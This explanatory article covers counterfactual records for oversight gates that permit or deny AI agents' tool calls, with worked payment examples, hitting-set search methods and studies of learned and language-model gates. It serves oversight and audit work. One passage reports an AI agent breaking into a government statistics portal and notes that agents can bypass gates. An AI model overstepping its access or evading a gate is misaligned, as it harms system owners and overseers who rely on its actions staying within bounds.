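# Counterfactual records of oversight decisions for AI agents

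## What is a counterfactual record of an oversight decision?

A counterfactual record is a log entry that stores an automated decision together with the smallest change to the facts that would have reversed it. The decision is made by an oversight gate, which is software between an AI agent and the systems it can act on that permits or denies each action before it runs. Suppose the gate denies a payment. An ordinary log entry contains the request and the denial. A counterfactual record also contains the fact that the gate would have permitted the payment if the vendor had been verified and a manager had approved it.

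### Agents, tool calls and gates

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions to complete it, with a language model choosing the actions and their order along the way. The agent acts through tools such as database queries, web requests, email and payment services. Each use of a tool is a tool call, a structured message that names the tool and supplies its inputs, called arguments. A customer-service agent might retrieve a ticket, look up the account, draft a reply and send it. It might take different actions on another run of the same task.

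This variability is the main argument for a gate. An organisation can write "never pay an unverified vendor" into the agent's instructions, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that instructions only make a violation less likely, since nothing blocks the action if the model proposes it anyway. A gate runs outside the agent and can block the action. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a gate that intercepts every request passing through AWS's agent gateway and checks it against written policies before the agent reaches the tool, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a refund only when the user is "John" and the amount is below $500. The gate denies whatever no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it.

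The gate's verdict is its answer, usually permit or deny, though some gates have a third option. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a design in which the gate can also send a lawful but consequential action to a human reviewer, and it records every decision whether or not the action goes ahead.

An ordinary decision log lists verdicts with enough detail to identify each one. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine that many companies use for access control, produces a typical one. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, an entry holds an identifier, the revision of the policy in force, the input, the result, the requester and the time, and it can also list rules that evaluated successfully. The documentation's sample entry records a request to read the salary page of someone called Bob, with the result "true", but the log format has no field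 for what would have made the result "false".

In *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, B (2026) writes that most audit tools create an entry when an action happens, so a refused action leaves no trace. B adds that very few systems keep a record of what they refused. B provides no survey to support this, but a counterfactual record of a denial does require a record of the denial itself.

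### The counterfactual explanation

The added part of the record comes from research on machine learning and law. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected without disclosing the model that made them. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant whose annual income is £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. The applicant learns how the model's output depends on their income, but not how the model works.

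In their general definition, a system returned one result because certain variables had certain values. Had those variables taken other stated values, with everything else constant, it would have returned a different result. Many such statements are true of any one decision (an income of £90,000 might also have secured the loan), so Wachter and colleagues prefer the one that alters the values as little as possible, and borrow from philosophy the phrase "closest possible world" for it. If D is the gate, x the facts it received and x′ a changed version of them, the task is to

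*find the x′ that minimises distance(x, x′), subject to D(x′) ≠ D(x).*

The distance is the rule for deciding which of two changes is smaller. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of rule open and note that several diverse counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use a slightly different test of smallness. They call a set of inputs an explanation if changing the whole set changes the decision but changing only part of it does not. By this test, a reversing change is minimal if dropping any part of it would leave the decision unchanged. The test suits gates well because it doesn't require a measure of distance.

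### A payment that the gate refuses

A company's purchasing agent asks to pay €4,200 to an unverified vendor, and no manager has approved the payment. The gate has one rule that denies any payment above €4,000 without a manager's approval and another that denies any payment to an unverified vendor. Both rules apply, so the verdict is deny. The verdicts for changed versions of the request are as follows.

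| Change to the request | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Deny |
| A manager approves | Deny |
| The amount falls to €4,000 | Deny |
| The vendor is verified | Deny |
| The vendor is verified and a manager approves | Permit |
| The vendor is verified and the amount falls to €4,000 | Permit |

No single change is enough. The two combinations that work are both minimal, because dropping either half of either one brings the denial back. An ordinary log entry for the decision might read:

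```
policy version   payments-7
requested by     purchasing agent
request          pay EUR 4,200 to vendor V
context          vendor verified: no
                 manager approval: no
verdict          deny
```

The counterfactual record keeps all of these lines and adds:

```
would have been permitted if
   (a) vendor verified: yes, and manager approval: yes
   (b) vendor verified: yes, and amount: EUR 4,000
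re-run check     (a) permit, (b) permit, under payments-7
```

The last line reports a re-run check, in which the system puts each changed request through the same version of the gate and confirms that the verdict flips. A person can find the changes by hand when there are two rules, but real policies need a search. Checking a proposed change is still easy, provided the gate always gives the same answer to the same facts.

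A reversing change differs from a reason, which is a smallest set of facts that forces the verdict whatever the other facts are. The refused payment has two reasons: the unverified vendor, and the high amount combined with the missing approval. Each reason is sufficient for a denial, so removing only one does not reverse the verdict. In the card payment example that Fernández-Loría and colleagues discuss, a system flags a transaction because it took place both abroad and at a casino. Both facts were necessary for the flag, so removing either one lifts it.

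Permitted actions have counterfactuals too. Suppose the agent asks to pay €3,900 to a verified vendor, again without approval, and the gate permits it. Adding just over €100 to the payment would have reversed the decision, as would the loss of the vendor's verified status. A decision's margin is the size of the smallest change that would reverse it. Counting only changes to the amount, the margin here is about €100. An ordinary entry doesn't mark this payment as a close call, although a reader who knew the limit could work it out. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations for positive decisions as well as negative ones. The positive ones may matter more to an auditor, since only permitted payments leave the bank.

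### Recourse

Much of the research on counterfactuals concerns a refused applicant who wants to know what to do next. Recourse is a change that reverses the verdict and that the requester can make while still asking for the same thing. Change (b) in the record above reverses the verdict, but if the vendor's invoice is for €4,200, a payment of €4,000 does not settle it. Only (a) is recourse, and only if someone in the company can verify the vendor and a manager is willing to approve.

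*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows how easily a correct explanation can fail to identify what would change a decision. In one case, a family applying for US public housing has assets above the limit and owns a home, either of which makes it ineligible. A language model's explanation correctly cites the assets, but if the family reduces them and reapplies, it is refused again because it still owns the home. The paper examines seven rule systems for access control and benefit eligibility. In six of them, at least 95% of denials with two or more reasons could not be reversed by addressing any single reason. These percentages weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they describe the rules and provide little evidence of how often real applicants face this problem.

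Recourse also depends on how facts in the world affect one another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a bank that lends when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 in savings, which is enough to reach the threshold. The counterfactual salary of $100,000 is therefore much higher than the applicant needs. Karimi and colleagues say that counterfactuals show people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), an explanation requires knowing only the relation between a model's inputs and its outputs, while a recommendation also requires knowing the causal relations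 among the inputs.

An auditor often does not need that causal knowledge, because an auditor reviews a decision already made. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) make a related distinction between recourse, which aims at a future decision, and contesting, which aims to undo a past one. They doubt that counterfactuals help with contesting as much as their advocates hope, particularly when the data is at fault. For instance, suppose that in the payment example procurement verified the vendor last week, but the gate read an out-of-date list. The record will correctly include a verified vendor among the things the payment needed, but it will not show that the vendor was already verified.

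### Three kinds of "what if"

Writers on AI agents use "counterfactual" for at least three different questions about a decision like this one, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

A counterfactual record of an oversight decision can state what change to the request or its context would have reversed the verdict. The gate and its policy stay fixed while the facts vary. Anyone with the stored facts and the same version of the gate can check the answer by running that gate on the changed facts.

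A counterfactual record can also show what a different policy would have decided about the same request. Raising the company's limit from €4,000 to €5,000, for example, would not have let the €4,200 payment through, because the vendor was still unverified. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the evidence that agent systems leave behind, uses "counterfactual" in roughly this sense when it tests whether someone could still re-derive the decision from a record if the policy or the budget changed. The usual method is replay, which means running a stored request through the gate again, under the old policy or a new one. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a decision record designed for the simplest version, in which an outside party repeats the original evaluation on identical inputs. Replay and the re-run check use the same mechanism, and a record that supports one contains most of what is needed for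 the other.

Re-running the gate cannot show what would have happened in the world if the verdict had been different. The vendor may have been a fraud, in which case the company would have lost €4,200, or honest, in which case the refusal held up a delivery. *ReplayRCA* (2026) approaches this question through a simulated back office. Before each irreversible action, an AI supervisor may let the agent proceed or, once per run, substitute another action, after which the agent continues alone and its success or failure can be observed. Fernández-Loría and colleagues explain why this question is separate from what caused the verdict. Changing a system's inputs and watching its output shows what caused the system's decision, but does not necessarily show anything about causes outside the system.

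From here on, a counterfactual record covers only the question about the request. That question is the narrowest of the three and the only one the gate can settle by itself. A record showing that a payment was €100 short of being refused does not show that the limit was sensible or that refusing the payment would have done any good.

### What people hope for, and what exists

A counterfactual record is meant to let someone reading the log see which facts determined a decision, and how close it was, without reconstructing the policy. For example, the requirement in Amazon's documentation limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule as written permits only amounts below $500. An ordinary entry would show that John's refund of exactly $500 was refused, but not whether the amount, the user or some other rule was responsible. A counterfactual record would show that the gate would have permitted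 $499, so the reader would know to check the comparison in the rule.

For denials, a counterfactual record can add little to a good ordinary log. In the €4,200 case, a gate that lists every failed rule gives the reader nearly all the information the counterfactual does, at least while the rules are this simple. The record adds more for permitted actions, because they have no failed rules to list.

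Auditors have reason to want better records of some kind. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicines spending broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and that OpenAI says it discovered this only 54 days later. However, a counterfactual record helps only with actions that pass through a gate. If an agent finds a way around the gate, there is no verdict to reverse.

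Existing logs leave gaps. *Brain API* (2026) compares its own decision record with the log of a conventional admission controller and finds that the log contains enough information to answer two of six audit questions, while the record contains enough to answer all six. The developers chose the questions, which makes the score less impressive. The alternatives listed in their record are also other ways of serving a request, rather than changes that would reverse the verdict.

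Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) describe a "counterfactual governance certificate" in *VeriWeave Govern*, which is the closest thing to a counterfactual record in a working agent gate. The certificate stores the decision, the minimal evidence that supported it, any missing evidence, the policy version and a set of changes that would have altered the decision. The gate itself recomputes the decision for each change. In their example, the gate allows an action, but it would have sent the action to human review without the supporting evidence, and denied it if the context had been secret data bound for an external destination. They tested the gate on 60,000 synthetic cases, but none of their six research questions concerns the certificates, so whether the certificates help anyone remains open.

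*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks every tool call against formal rules and returns any failed rules with a hint. A separate search looks for a nearby call that still does what the user wanted, and it proves that the policy allows that call. The search found such a repair for 88 of 252 stored denials that arose from the values in the call, typically within two milliseconds. It is meant to help the agent finish its task rather than to inform an auditor, and the running gate does not yet use it.

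No published study appears to have compared how auditors perform with and without counterfactuals in agent logs. Most evidence about the value of these records therefore comes from related research on loan applicants, benefit rules and access control, where the person reading the explanation is usually the one the system turned down.

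## How is the smallest reversing change found when the gate follows rules?

A gate built from written rules always gives the same verdict for the same facts, so a program can work out its reversing changes exactly. The method comes from Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), which considers systems whose behaviour contradicts their design. One example is an adding circuit with five components that receives the inputs 1, 0 and 1 and gets both output digits wrong. Some groups of components cannot all be working, given that output. Reiter proved that the smallest sets of faults that could explain the error are the smallest sets that include at least one component from every such group. The same theorem applies to a gate, with facts in place of components and a verdict in place of the faulty output.

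### Reasons and reversing changes

Let *x* be the request that the gate received, with all its facts, and *D* the gate. A set of facts *S* forces the verdict if changing the other facts can make no difference:

*D(y) = D(x) for every request y that agrees with x on S.*

A reason is a set that forces the verdict and contains no smaller set that does. The reasons for refusing the €4,200 payment are {vendor} and {amount, approval}.

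A set of facts *C* can reverse the verdict if changing only those facts can make a difference:

*D(y) ≠ D(x) for some request y that differs from x only on C.*

The set is minimal if no smaller part of it can reverse the verdict. The payment has two such sets, {amount, vendor} and {approval, vendor}. Researchers usually call reasons "abductive explanations" or "sufficient reasons", and call minimal reversing sets "contrastive explanations".

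### Why a change must touch every reason

Changing a set of facts can reverse a verdict exactly when the set includes at least one fact from every reason. If a set *C* includes no fact from some reason, that reason stays intact when only the facts in *C* change, and it forces the same verdict. Conversely, if no change to *C* reverses the verdict, the facts outside *C* force it by themselves. Removing facts from those outside *C* until no more can be removed without losing this property leaves a reason with no facts in *C*.

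A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some set without one. The minimal reversing changes are the minimal hitting sets of the reasons. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) derived this result for machine-learning models from Reiter's theorem in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. The reasons are also the minimal hitting sets of the reversing changes. It follows that a fact belongs to some reason if and only if it belongs to some minimal reversing change, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) sets out. For example, if the time of day never affects the gate's verdict, it will not appear in any reason or minimal reversing change.

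In the payment example, removing the reason {vendor} requires changing the vendor's status, and removing {amount, approval} requires changing either the amount or the approval. The two reversing changes are therefore vendor status with amount, and vendor status with approval. Verifying the vendor alone does not get the payment through, because a single fact can reverse a verdict only if it appears in every reason.

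How much this matters depends on how far a policy's reasons overlap. Arunkumar V analyses a synthetic gate for agents' tool calls that has ten facts and eight blocking rules. Of the 67,876 combinations of facts that it blocks, 24,308 have two or more reasons. Among those, changing only the facts in one reason leaves the call blocked 70% of the time. Even with four or more reasons, the smallest reversing change averages only 2.2 facts, because the reasons share facts. Arunkumar V also examined access-control and benefit rules, where reasons overlap much less. Under these rules, the smallest change averages 1.9 facts for denials with two reasons, 2.9 for three, and 4.5 for four or more.

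The theorem also covers permits. The permit for the €3,900 payment to a verified vendor, without approval, has a single reason, {amount, vendor}, because those two facts guarantee a permit whether or not a manager approves. Changing either one can reverse the verdict. If a manager had also approved the payment, {approval, vendor} would be a second reason, and raising the amount would reverse the verdict only if the approval were also removed.

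The record has to state the new values as well as which facts change. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* that a set of facts only establishes that some new values for them would change the verdict. Lowering the €3,900 payment to €2,000, for example, changes the amount but not the verdict. The record may also have to state which other facts must stay the same. A payment of €4,100 leads to a denial only if the approval is missing, whereas an unverified vendor always leads to one. Their method identifies these supporting facts by computing a reason for the verdict on the changed request. At €4,100 that reason is {amount, approval}. The amount is the fact that changed, so the missing approval is the one that must stay the same. A counterfactual in this form covers every request that meets its conditions, rather than one hypothetical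 request.

### Searching for the changes

The obvious method is to try changing each fact alone, then every pair, and so on. With ten facts there are 1,024 sets to try, and with thirty there are more than a billion. Reiter rejected this method as too inefficient for systems with many components, but it is practical for small gates. The seven rule systems that Arunkumar V studied have between 576 and 5,376 possible combinations of facts, few enough to evaluate all of them.

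For larger gates, the hitting-set result narrows the search. The 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues adapts an algorithm that uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

1. Choose a minimal set of facts that touches every reversing change found so far and does not contain any reason found so far. At the start, this is the empty set.
2. Hold those facts at their original values and use the solver to look for a request with a different verdict.
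3. If no such request exists, the set is a reason.
4. If one exists, hold further facts at their original values, one at a time, wherever a different verdict remains possible. The facts left free are a minimal reversing change.
5. Repeat until step 1 has no sets left to choose.

For the refused payment, a run might go like this.

| Facts held at their original values | Is a permit still possible? | What the search learns |
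|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Reversing change {approval, vendor} |
| Vendor | No | Reason {vendor} |
| Approval | Yes | Reversing change {amount, vendor} |
| Amount and approval | No | Reason {amount, approval} |

Any further set that touched both changes would contain one of the two reasons, so the search stops with both lists complete.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on models that each combine at least 50 small decision trees, trained on six public datasets. Finding every reason and every minimal change for one decision took an average of 16 solver calls and 0.1 seconds on a set of loans. On a set of German credit applications it took an average of 748 calls and 17 seconds, and the slowest decision took 193 seconds. A gate with a few dozen written rules should usually be easier to analyse than these models, but the number of answers can still become a problem. If ten independent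 rules each deny a request because of two facts, and no two rules share a fact, each minimal reversing change alters one fact per rule, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Because the output can be exponentially large, researchers usually measure running time against the combined size of the input and output, as *Discovery of the D-basis in binary tables based on hypergraph dualization* (2015) explains. In *The minimal hitting set generation problem*, Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona (2016) surveyed twenty algorithms for listing minimal hitting sets and described the problem's computational complexity as unknown.

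A record doesn't need the whole list of minimal changes, and finding one takes much less computation. Ignatiev and colleagues note that it also takes fewer solver calls than finding one reason, because the number of calls can grow with the logarithm of the problem's size rather than in proportion to it. But a minimal change may not be the one with the fewest facts. Finding a hitting set with the fewest members is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large case. In practice, modern solvers can often find one, according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023).

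The form of the policy also affects how much computation the search takes. The payment gate denies a request if any one of its rules matches, so triggering one rule reverses a permit. A program can go through the rules once, list the conditions that the request does not yet meet for each, and discard any list that contains a shorter one. To reverse a denial, the program must stop every matching rule from matching without triggering another. This requires a hitting set, which is a set that includes at least one condition from each matching rule. If a policy contains only rules that permit, reversing a denial is easier than reversing a permit.

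Both cases are easy for a decision tree, which tests one fact at a time and follows a branch for each answer until it reaches a verdict. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that, for yes-or-no facts, a program can find every minimal change in polynomial time. The program compares the request with each branch that ends in the other verdict and records the differences. Some gates, including the synthetic tool-call gate, instead use an ordered list in which the first matching rule decides. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) applies the same definitions to these lists and computes the answers with solvers.

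### Goal facts and immutable facts

Some changes reverse the verdict only by turning the request into a different one. To exclude them, Arunkumar V marks the facts that describe what the requester is asking for as goal facts, which must stay fixed. After the goal facts are deleted from every reason, the remaining changes are the sets that include at least one fact from each shortened reason. When the €4,200 payment has to settle an invoice, the amount is a goal fact. The reason {amount, approval} shrinks to {approval}, which leaves {approval, vendor} as the only change.

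The choice of goal facts can completely change the results. Gatekeeper, a tool that checks requests to run software on a Kubernetes cluster, has a rule against containers with elevated privileges. The rule does not apply to updates. If the search may change the request type, relabelling the request as an update reverses every denial under the rule. If the request type is fixed, every offending container has to change. Under this restriction, Arunkumar V found 56 combinations of facts with two or more reasons for denial, and addressing only one reason was not enough in any of them.

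A fact is immutable if nobody could reasonably tell the requester to change it. Arunkumar V treats being a citizen, elderly or disabled as immutable in the rules for US food assistance, and ownership of the document as immutable in a document-sharing policy. These classifications involve judgement. For example, a three-year ban from public housing after a drug-related eviction counts as changeable because it expires and has an exception for rehabilitation. Arunkumar V acknowledges that different choices would change the results.

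Sometimes every fact in a reason is either immutable or part of the goal. Deleting those facts leaves an empty set, so no allowed change can remove the reason and the requester has no recourse. This would happen if the company also refused all agent payments above €10,000 and the invoice was for €12,000. Among denials with several reasons, Arunkumar V found no recourse in 45% of cases under the food-assistance rules, 70% under the student-aid rules and 86% under the public-housing rules, counting every combination of facts equally. If an auditor still wants to know what determined the verdict, the search can run again with the goal and immutable facts free to change, provided the record does not present the result as advice.

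### Two implementations

VeriWeave Govern, the agent gate whose "counterfactual governance certificates" Mohsenzadegan and colleagues describe, has three possible verdicts. Its decision rule is:

- deny the action if any matching rule requires a denial;
- otherwise send it to human review if a matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing or unacceptable, or if no rule matches;
- otherwise allow it.

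This rule explains the verdicts in the paper's example of an allowed action. Removing the supporting evidence leaves a requirement unmet, so the verdict becomes review. Sending secret data to an external destination triggers a prohibition, so the verdict becomes deny. The gate recomputes each verdict itself, so every certificate includes a check by re-running the gate.

With three verdicts, "reversing" a decision can mean changing it to any other verdict or to a particular one, such as from allow to deny rather than to review. The hitting-set result covers only the first kind of change (Ignatiev et al., 2020). A program can still find a minimal change of the second kind. It starts with all facts free and the desired verdict required, then goes through the facts one at a time, fixing each at its original value if the desired verdict remains possible.

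Mohsenzadegan and colleagues do not explain how their gate selects the changes it tries, or show that those changes are minimal. The change from allow to deny alters both the destination and the sensitivity of the data. It is minimal only if neither alteration is enough by itself, which the paper does not show. The experiments did not test the certificates or establish how long they take to produce. The reported response times include matching rules, checking evidence and writing the audit entry, but the paper does not mention certificates among the timed steps. The paper suggests recomputing certificates under a proposed policy before it takes effect, to see which actions it would newly allow, review or deny, but does not test this.

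In *EXTree*, Chowdary and Sural (2026) measure the computational resources used to search for a reversing change. Their system is for attribute-based access control, in which rules refer to attributes of the user, the resource and the environment. It stores a policy as a tree in which each level tests one attribute and each complete path grants access. The policy contains only rules that grant access, so a request is denied when it reaches a point with no matching branch. From there, the system searches nearby branches for a path that grants access.

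Each attribute that would have to change adds a weight to the path's total, and a higher weight means the attribute is harder to change. The default weights are 0 to 40 for the surroundings, 50 to 90 for users and 80 to 100 for resources. Limits on the length of the search and the number of changes keep the work manageable. The table shows results for a version that tries the lowest-weight changes first and stops at the first success.

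| Policy | Attributes nearest the root | Denials with a change found | Average search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 1,000 rules | Hardest to change | 95% | 1.23 ms |
| Synthetic, 1,000 rules | Most informative | 0% | not applicable |
| Synthetic, 2,000 rules | Hardest to change | 100% | 2.22 ms |
| Synthetic, 2,000 rules | Most informative | 80% | 23.77 ms |
| Healthcare, 6 rules | Hardest to change | 100% | 0.04 ms |
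| Healthcare, 6 rules | Most informative | 100% | 0.05 ms |

On the policy with 2,000 rules, an ordinary decision takes about 0.03 milliseconds, and the faster search takes roughly 75 times as long, or about two milliseconds. But the search runs only after a denial, and the delay is negligible for most agents.

For the policy with 1,000 rules, one search found a change for 95% of denials and the other found none, even though both trees represent the same policy. A failed search therefore does not show that no reversing change exists, and a record should distinguish these cases rather than leave both blank. Hiding parts of the policy from the requester can also make the search fail. When Chowdary and Sural hid 30% of the attribute values on this policy, the system found changes for 82% of denials. When they hid 60%, it found changes for only 13%.

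These policies contain only permit rules, so a single pass through the rules would also find every minimal change that reverses a denial. Chowdary and Sural argue that scanning the whole policy scales poorly, but they do not report how long it would take.

Re-running the proposed change through the rules would also have caught a mistake in the paper's worked example. The three rules grant access to administrators, to interns with medium clearance, and to managers in human resources with low clearance. The gate denies access to a manager in human resources with medium clearance. According to the paper, the lowest-cost remedy is to move the manager to the finance department, at a cost of 50, but none of the rules would permit that request. Lowering the manager's clearance, at a cost of 70, would satisfy the third rule.

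## Can it be found when the gate is a learned model or a language model?

A learned model has no written rules for a solver to work through. A program can still search for a change that reverses the model's verdict and confirm it by re-running the model, but it usually can't prove that no smaller change exists. Language models are harder still, because they can give the same request different verdicts on different runs.

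### Searching a learned model

Suppose the payment gate is a neural network that learned from past payments. It gives each request a risk score and denies any request that scores 0.5 or more. Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by choosing the changed request x′ that minimises

*λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).*

- f(x′) is the model's score for the changed request.
- y′ is the score the search aims for, which here must be below 0.5.
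- (f(x′) − y′)² is the penalty for missing that score, and it grows quickly as the miss gets larger.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the original request and the changed one, so it penalises large changes.
- λ sets how much a miss counts against the size of the change.

Training a model adjusts its weights to fit the data. This search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data instead, so the same optimisation software can do both.

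When λ is small, the best solution leaves the request unchanged. The program therefore solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. Suppose the request is for €8,000, only the amount can change, and the score rises by 0.1 for every €1,000. If distance is the change in thousands of euros and the target score is 0.45, the search goes as follows.

| λ | Best amount | Score | Verdict |
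|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €8,000 | 0.80 | Deny |
| 50 | €5,500 | 0.55 | Deny |
| 500 | €4,600 | 0.46 | Permit |

The gate would have permitted any amount below €5,000, so the search overshoots by about €400. A record that gave a reduction to €4,600 as the smallest change would overstate the margin. The program can correct this by testing amounts between €4,600 and €8,000.

With many inputs, the search can also get stuck at a local minimum, where every small adjustment makes the result worse even though a better answer exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result, and they suggest offering the others as alternative counterfactuals. Random restarts make a poor answer less likely but don't rule one out. The usual optimisers also rely on measuring how the score changes when each input changes slightly, so an outside auditor who sees only verdicts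 would have to use a slower method, such as trial and error.

### Changes that could not happen

The smallest change to a model's input may describe a request that nobody could make. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. The answers included race values of 0.3 and −0.4. To prevent this, they ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the answer closer to the student's original data. Some answers then required an earlier grade average of −1.6 or 8.4, until they changed how they measured distance.

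The problem is worse for images because they have so many inputs. An adversarial perturbation is a slight change to an image, often too small for people to notice, that makes a model classify it differently. Wachter and colleagues point out that searching for one is the same task as searching for a counterfactual, given a suitable measure of distance. The altered images appear to fall just outside the range of real images. If a gate screened scanned invoices, the smallest change that reversed its decision might be a faint pattern of altered pixels. That change would show an auditor that the gate is fragile, but not why it rejected the invoice. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether a counterfactual is possible matters at least as much as how close it is.

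A search can avoid impossible requests by considering only real ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tests how well language models explain their decisions. They used existing cases from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, rather than inventing altered ones. A gate's log could similarly supply the most similar past request with the opposite verdict as a counterfactual. That request would be real, but it may not show the smallest change that would reverse the verdict, especially if the log is short.

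### Editing text

A language-model gate reads the request, its context and often the policy as text. The easiest way to search for a change that would reverse the gate's decision is to keep the facts in separate fields and use a template to turn them into sentences. A search program can then change "vendor verified: no" to "yes" without changing anything else. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used templates like this to measure the distance between cases by their underlying facts rather than their wording.

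Free text, such as an email that the agent wants to send, has no fields. Programs typically replace individual words and test each new version. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, measure the size of such edits in two ways. One is based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other:

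*closeness = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text.*

Turning "approved" into "not approved" adds four characters, counting the space, for a total of twelve, so the closeness is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. The same edit in a thousand-character request would score above 0.99, although it reverses the meaning. A harmless paraphrase could score much lower. The other measure compares numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. Kalyvas and colleagues don't claim that either measure finds the smallest possible edit, since there are far too many texts to check.

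A change in presentation can also reverse a verdict. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four models whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system or skip the inspection. For each model, Tafveez selected 25 borderline cases in which the model had skipped the inspection. The original text mentioned only scattered background records that might be relevant, and Tafveez replaced this with a mention of a named report that might exist. The stated risk and the possible finding stayed the same, but 48% to 80% of the decisions flipped, depending on the model.

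These percentages apply only to close decisions. Across the whole benchmark, between 74% and 97% of matched cases stayed the same when the presentation changed. Tafveez also had to reword the descriptions of probability and severity, so the report may not be the only cause. Even so, the smallest change that reverses a language-model gate's decision could be a change in wording that is irrelevant to whether the action should go ahead. An auditor would want to know about it, but would treat it as a fault in the gate rather than a reason for the denial.

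### Verdicts that vary between runs

A language model usually generates its answer by random sampling, so a gate built on one has a denial rate for each request rather than a fixed verdict. How the server groups requests and rounds numbers can also change the output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that tests of models' explanations should allow for this variation and not treat a single run as conclusive, and the same applies to a check that re-runs the gate.

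Suppose the gate denies a request in 8 of 10 runs before an edit and in 3 of 10 after it. Even if the edit had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, according to a two-sided Fisher's exact test (p ≈ 0.07). The test assumes that the 11 denials fell at random among the 20 runs. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten runs came before the edit, and 12,892 of them divide the denials at least as unevenly as 8 to 3.

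Running each version 20 times with the same proportions, 16 denials before the edit and 6 after, would give a p-value of about 0.004. That would be good evidence that the edit lowered the denial rate, but showing that it reversed the verdict requires more. If the gate's verdict is whatever it returns most often, the denial rate must fall from above half to below half. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends to 54% with six denials in 20 runs, and to 65% with three in 10.

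Searching through many edits makes false results more likely. If the gate denies a request 60% of the time, an edit that has no effect will produce three or fewer denials in ten runs about 5% of the time. If a program tries 50 such edits, two or three of them will look successful on average. The program should therefore confirm its chosen edit with new runs.

Xu (2026) proves in *The Oversight Gap* that the number of runs needed to detect a difference of size ε grows in proportion to 1/ε². Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes about four times as many runs.

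The smallest change that reverses a verdict tends to fall where verdicts vary most. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the same set of cases under 50 differently worded prompts. Its predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary between the two answers, and a minimal change ends just past that boundary. A slightly larger change may be more useful in a record if it reverses the verdict reliably. The record should also give the counts, such as 16 denials in 20 runs before the change and 6 in 20 after it, because "would have been permitted" alone overstates how consistent the gate's verdicts are.

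### Asking the model itself

Asking a language model what would have changed its verdict would take much less computation than testing hundreds of edits. Researchers call its answer a self-generated counterfactual. The answer is valid if the model reverses its verdict on the changed request, and minimal if no smaller change would work.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues measured both properties for seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They built three tasks with two to four features each: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had at most about 1,920 possible cases, so they could collect a model's prediction for every case and, for any given case, find the nearest one with the opposite prediction. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and tested it in a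 new conversation.

When the models were asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, they usually gave a valid one, but it was far too large. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but on the heart disease task they were, on average, half the span of the dataset further from the original than necessary. When o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time.

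When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the models made changes that were too small. On the income task, the average share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36%. Averaged over all models and tasks, the share that matched a true smallest change was 15% with this prompt and 3% with the open-ended one.

A payment gate with the same weakness might report that it would have permitted a €1 payment to a verified vendor with a manager's approval, which would be true but nearly useless. Or it might falsely report that a small reduction in the amount would have been enough. A re-run check catches the false claim but passes the useless one, because it tests only whether the change works, not whether a smaller one would. To find out whether a valid change is larger than necessary, a program has to undo parts of it and run the gate again.

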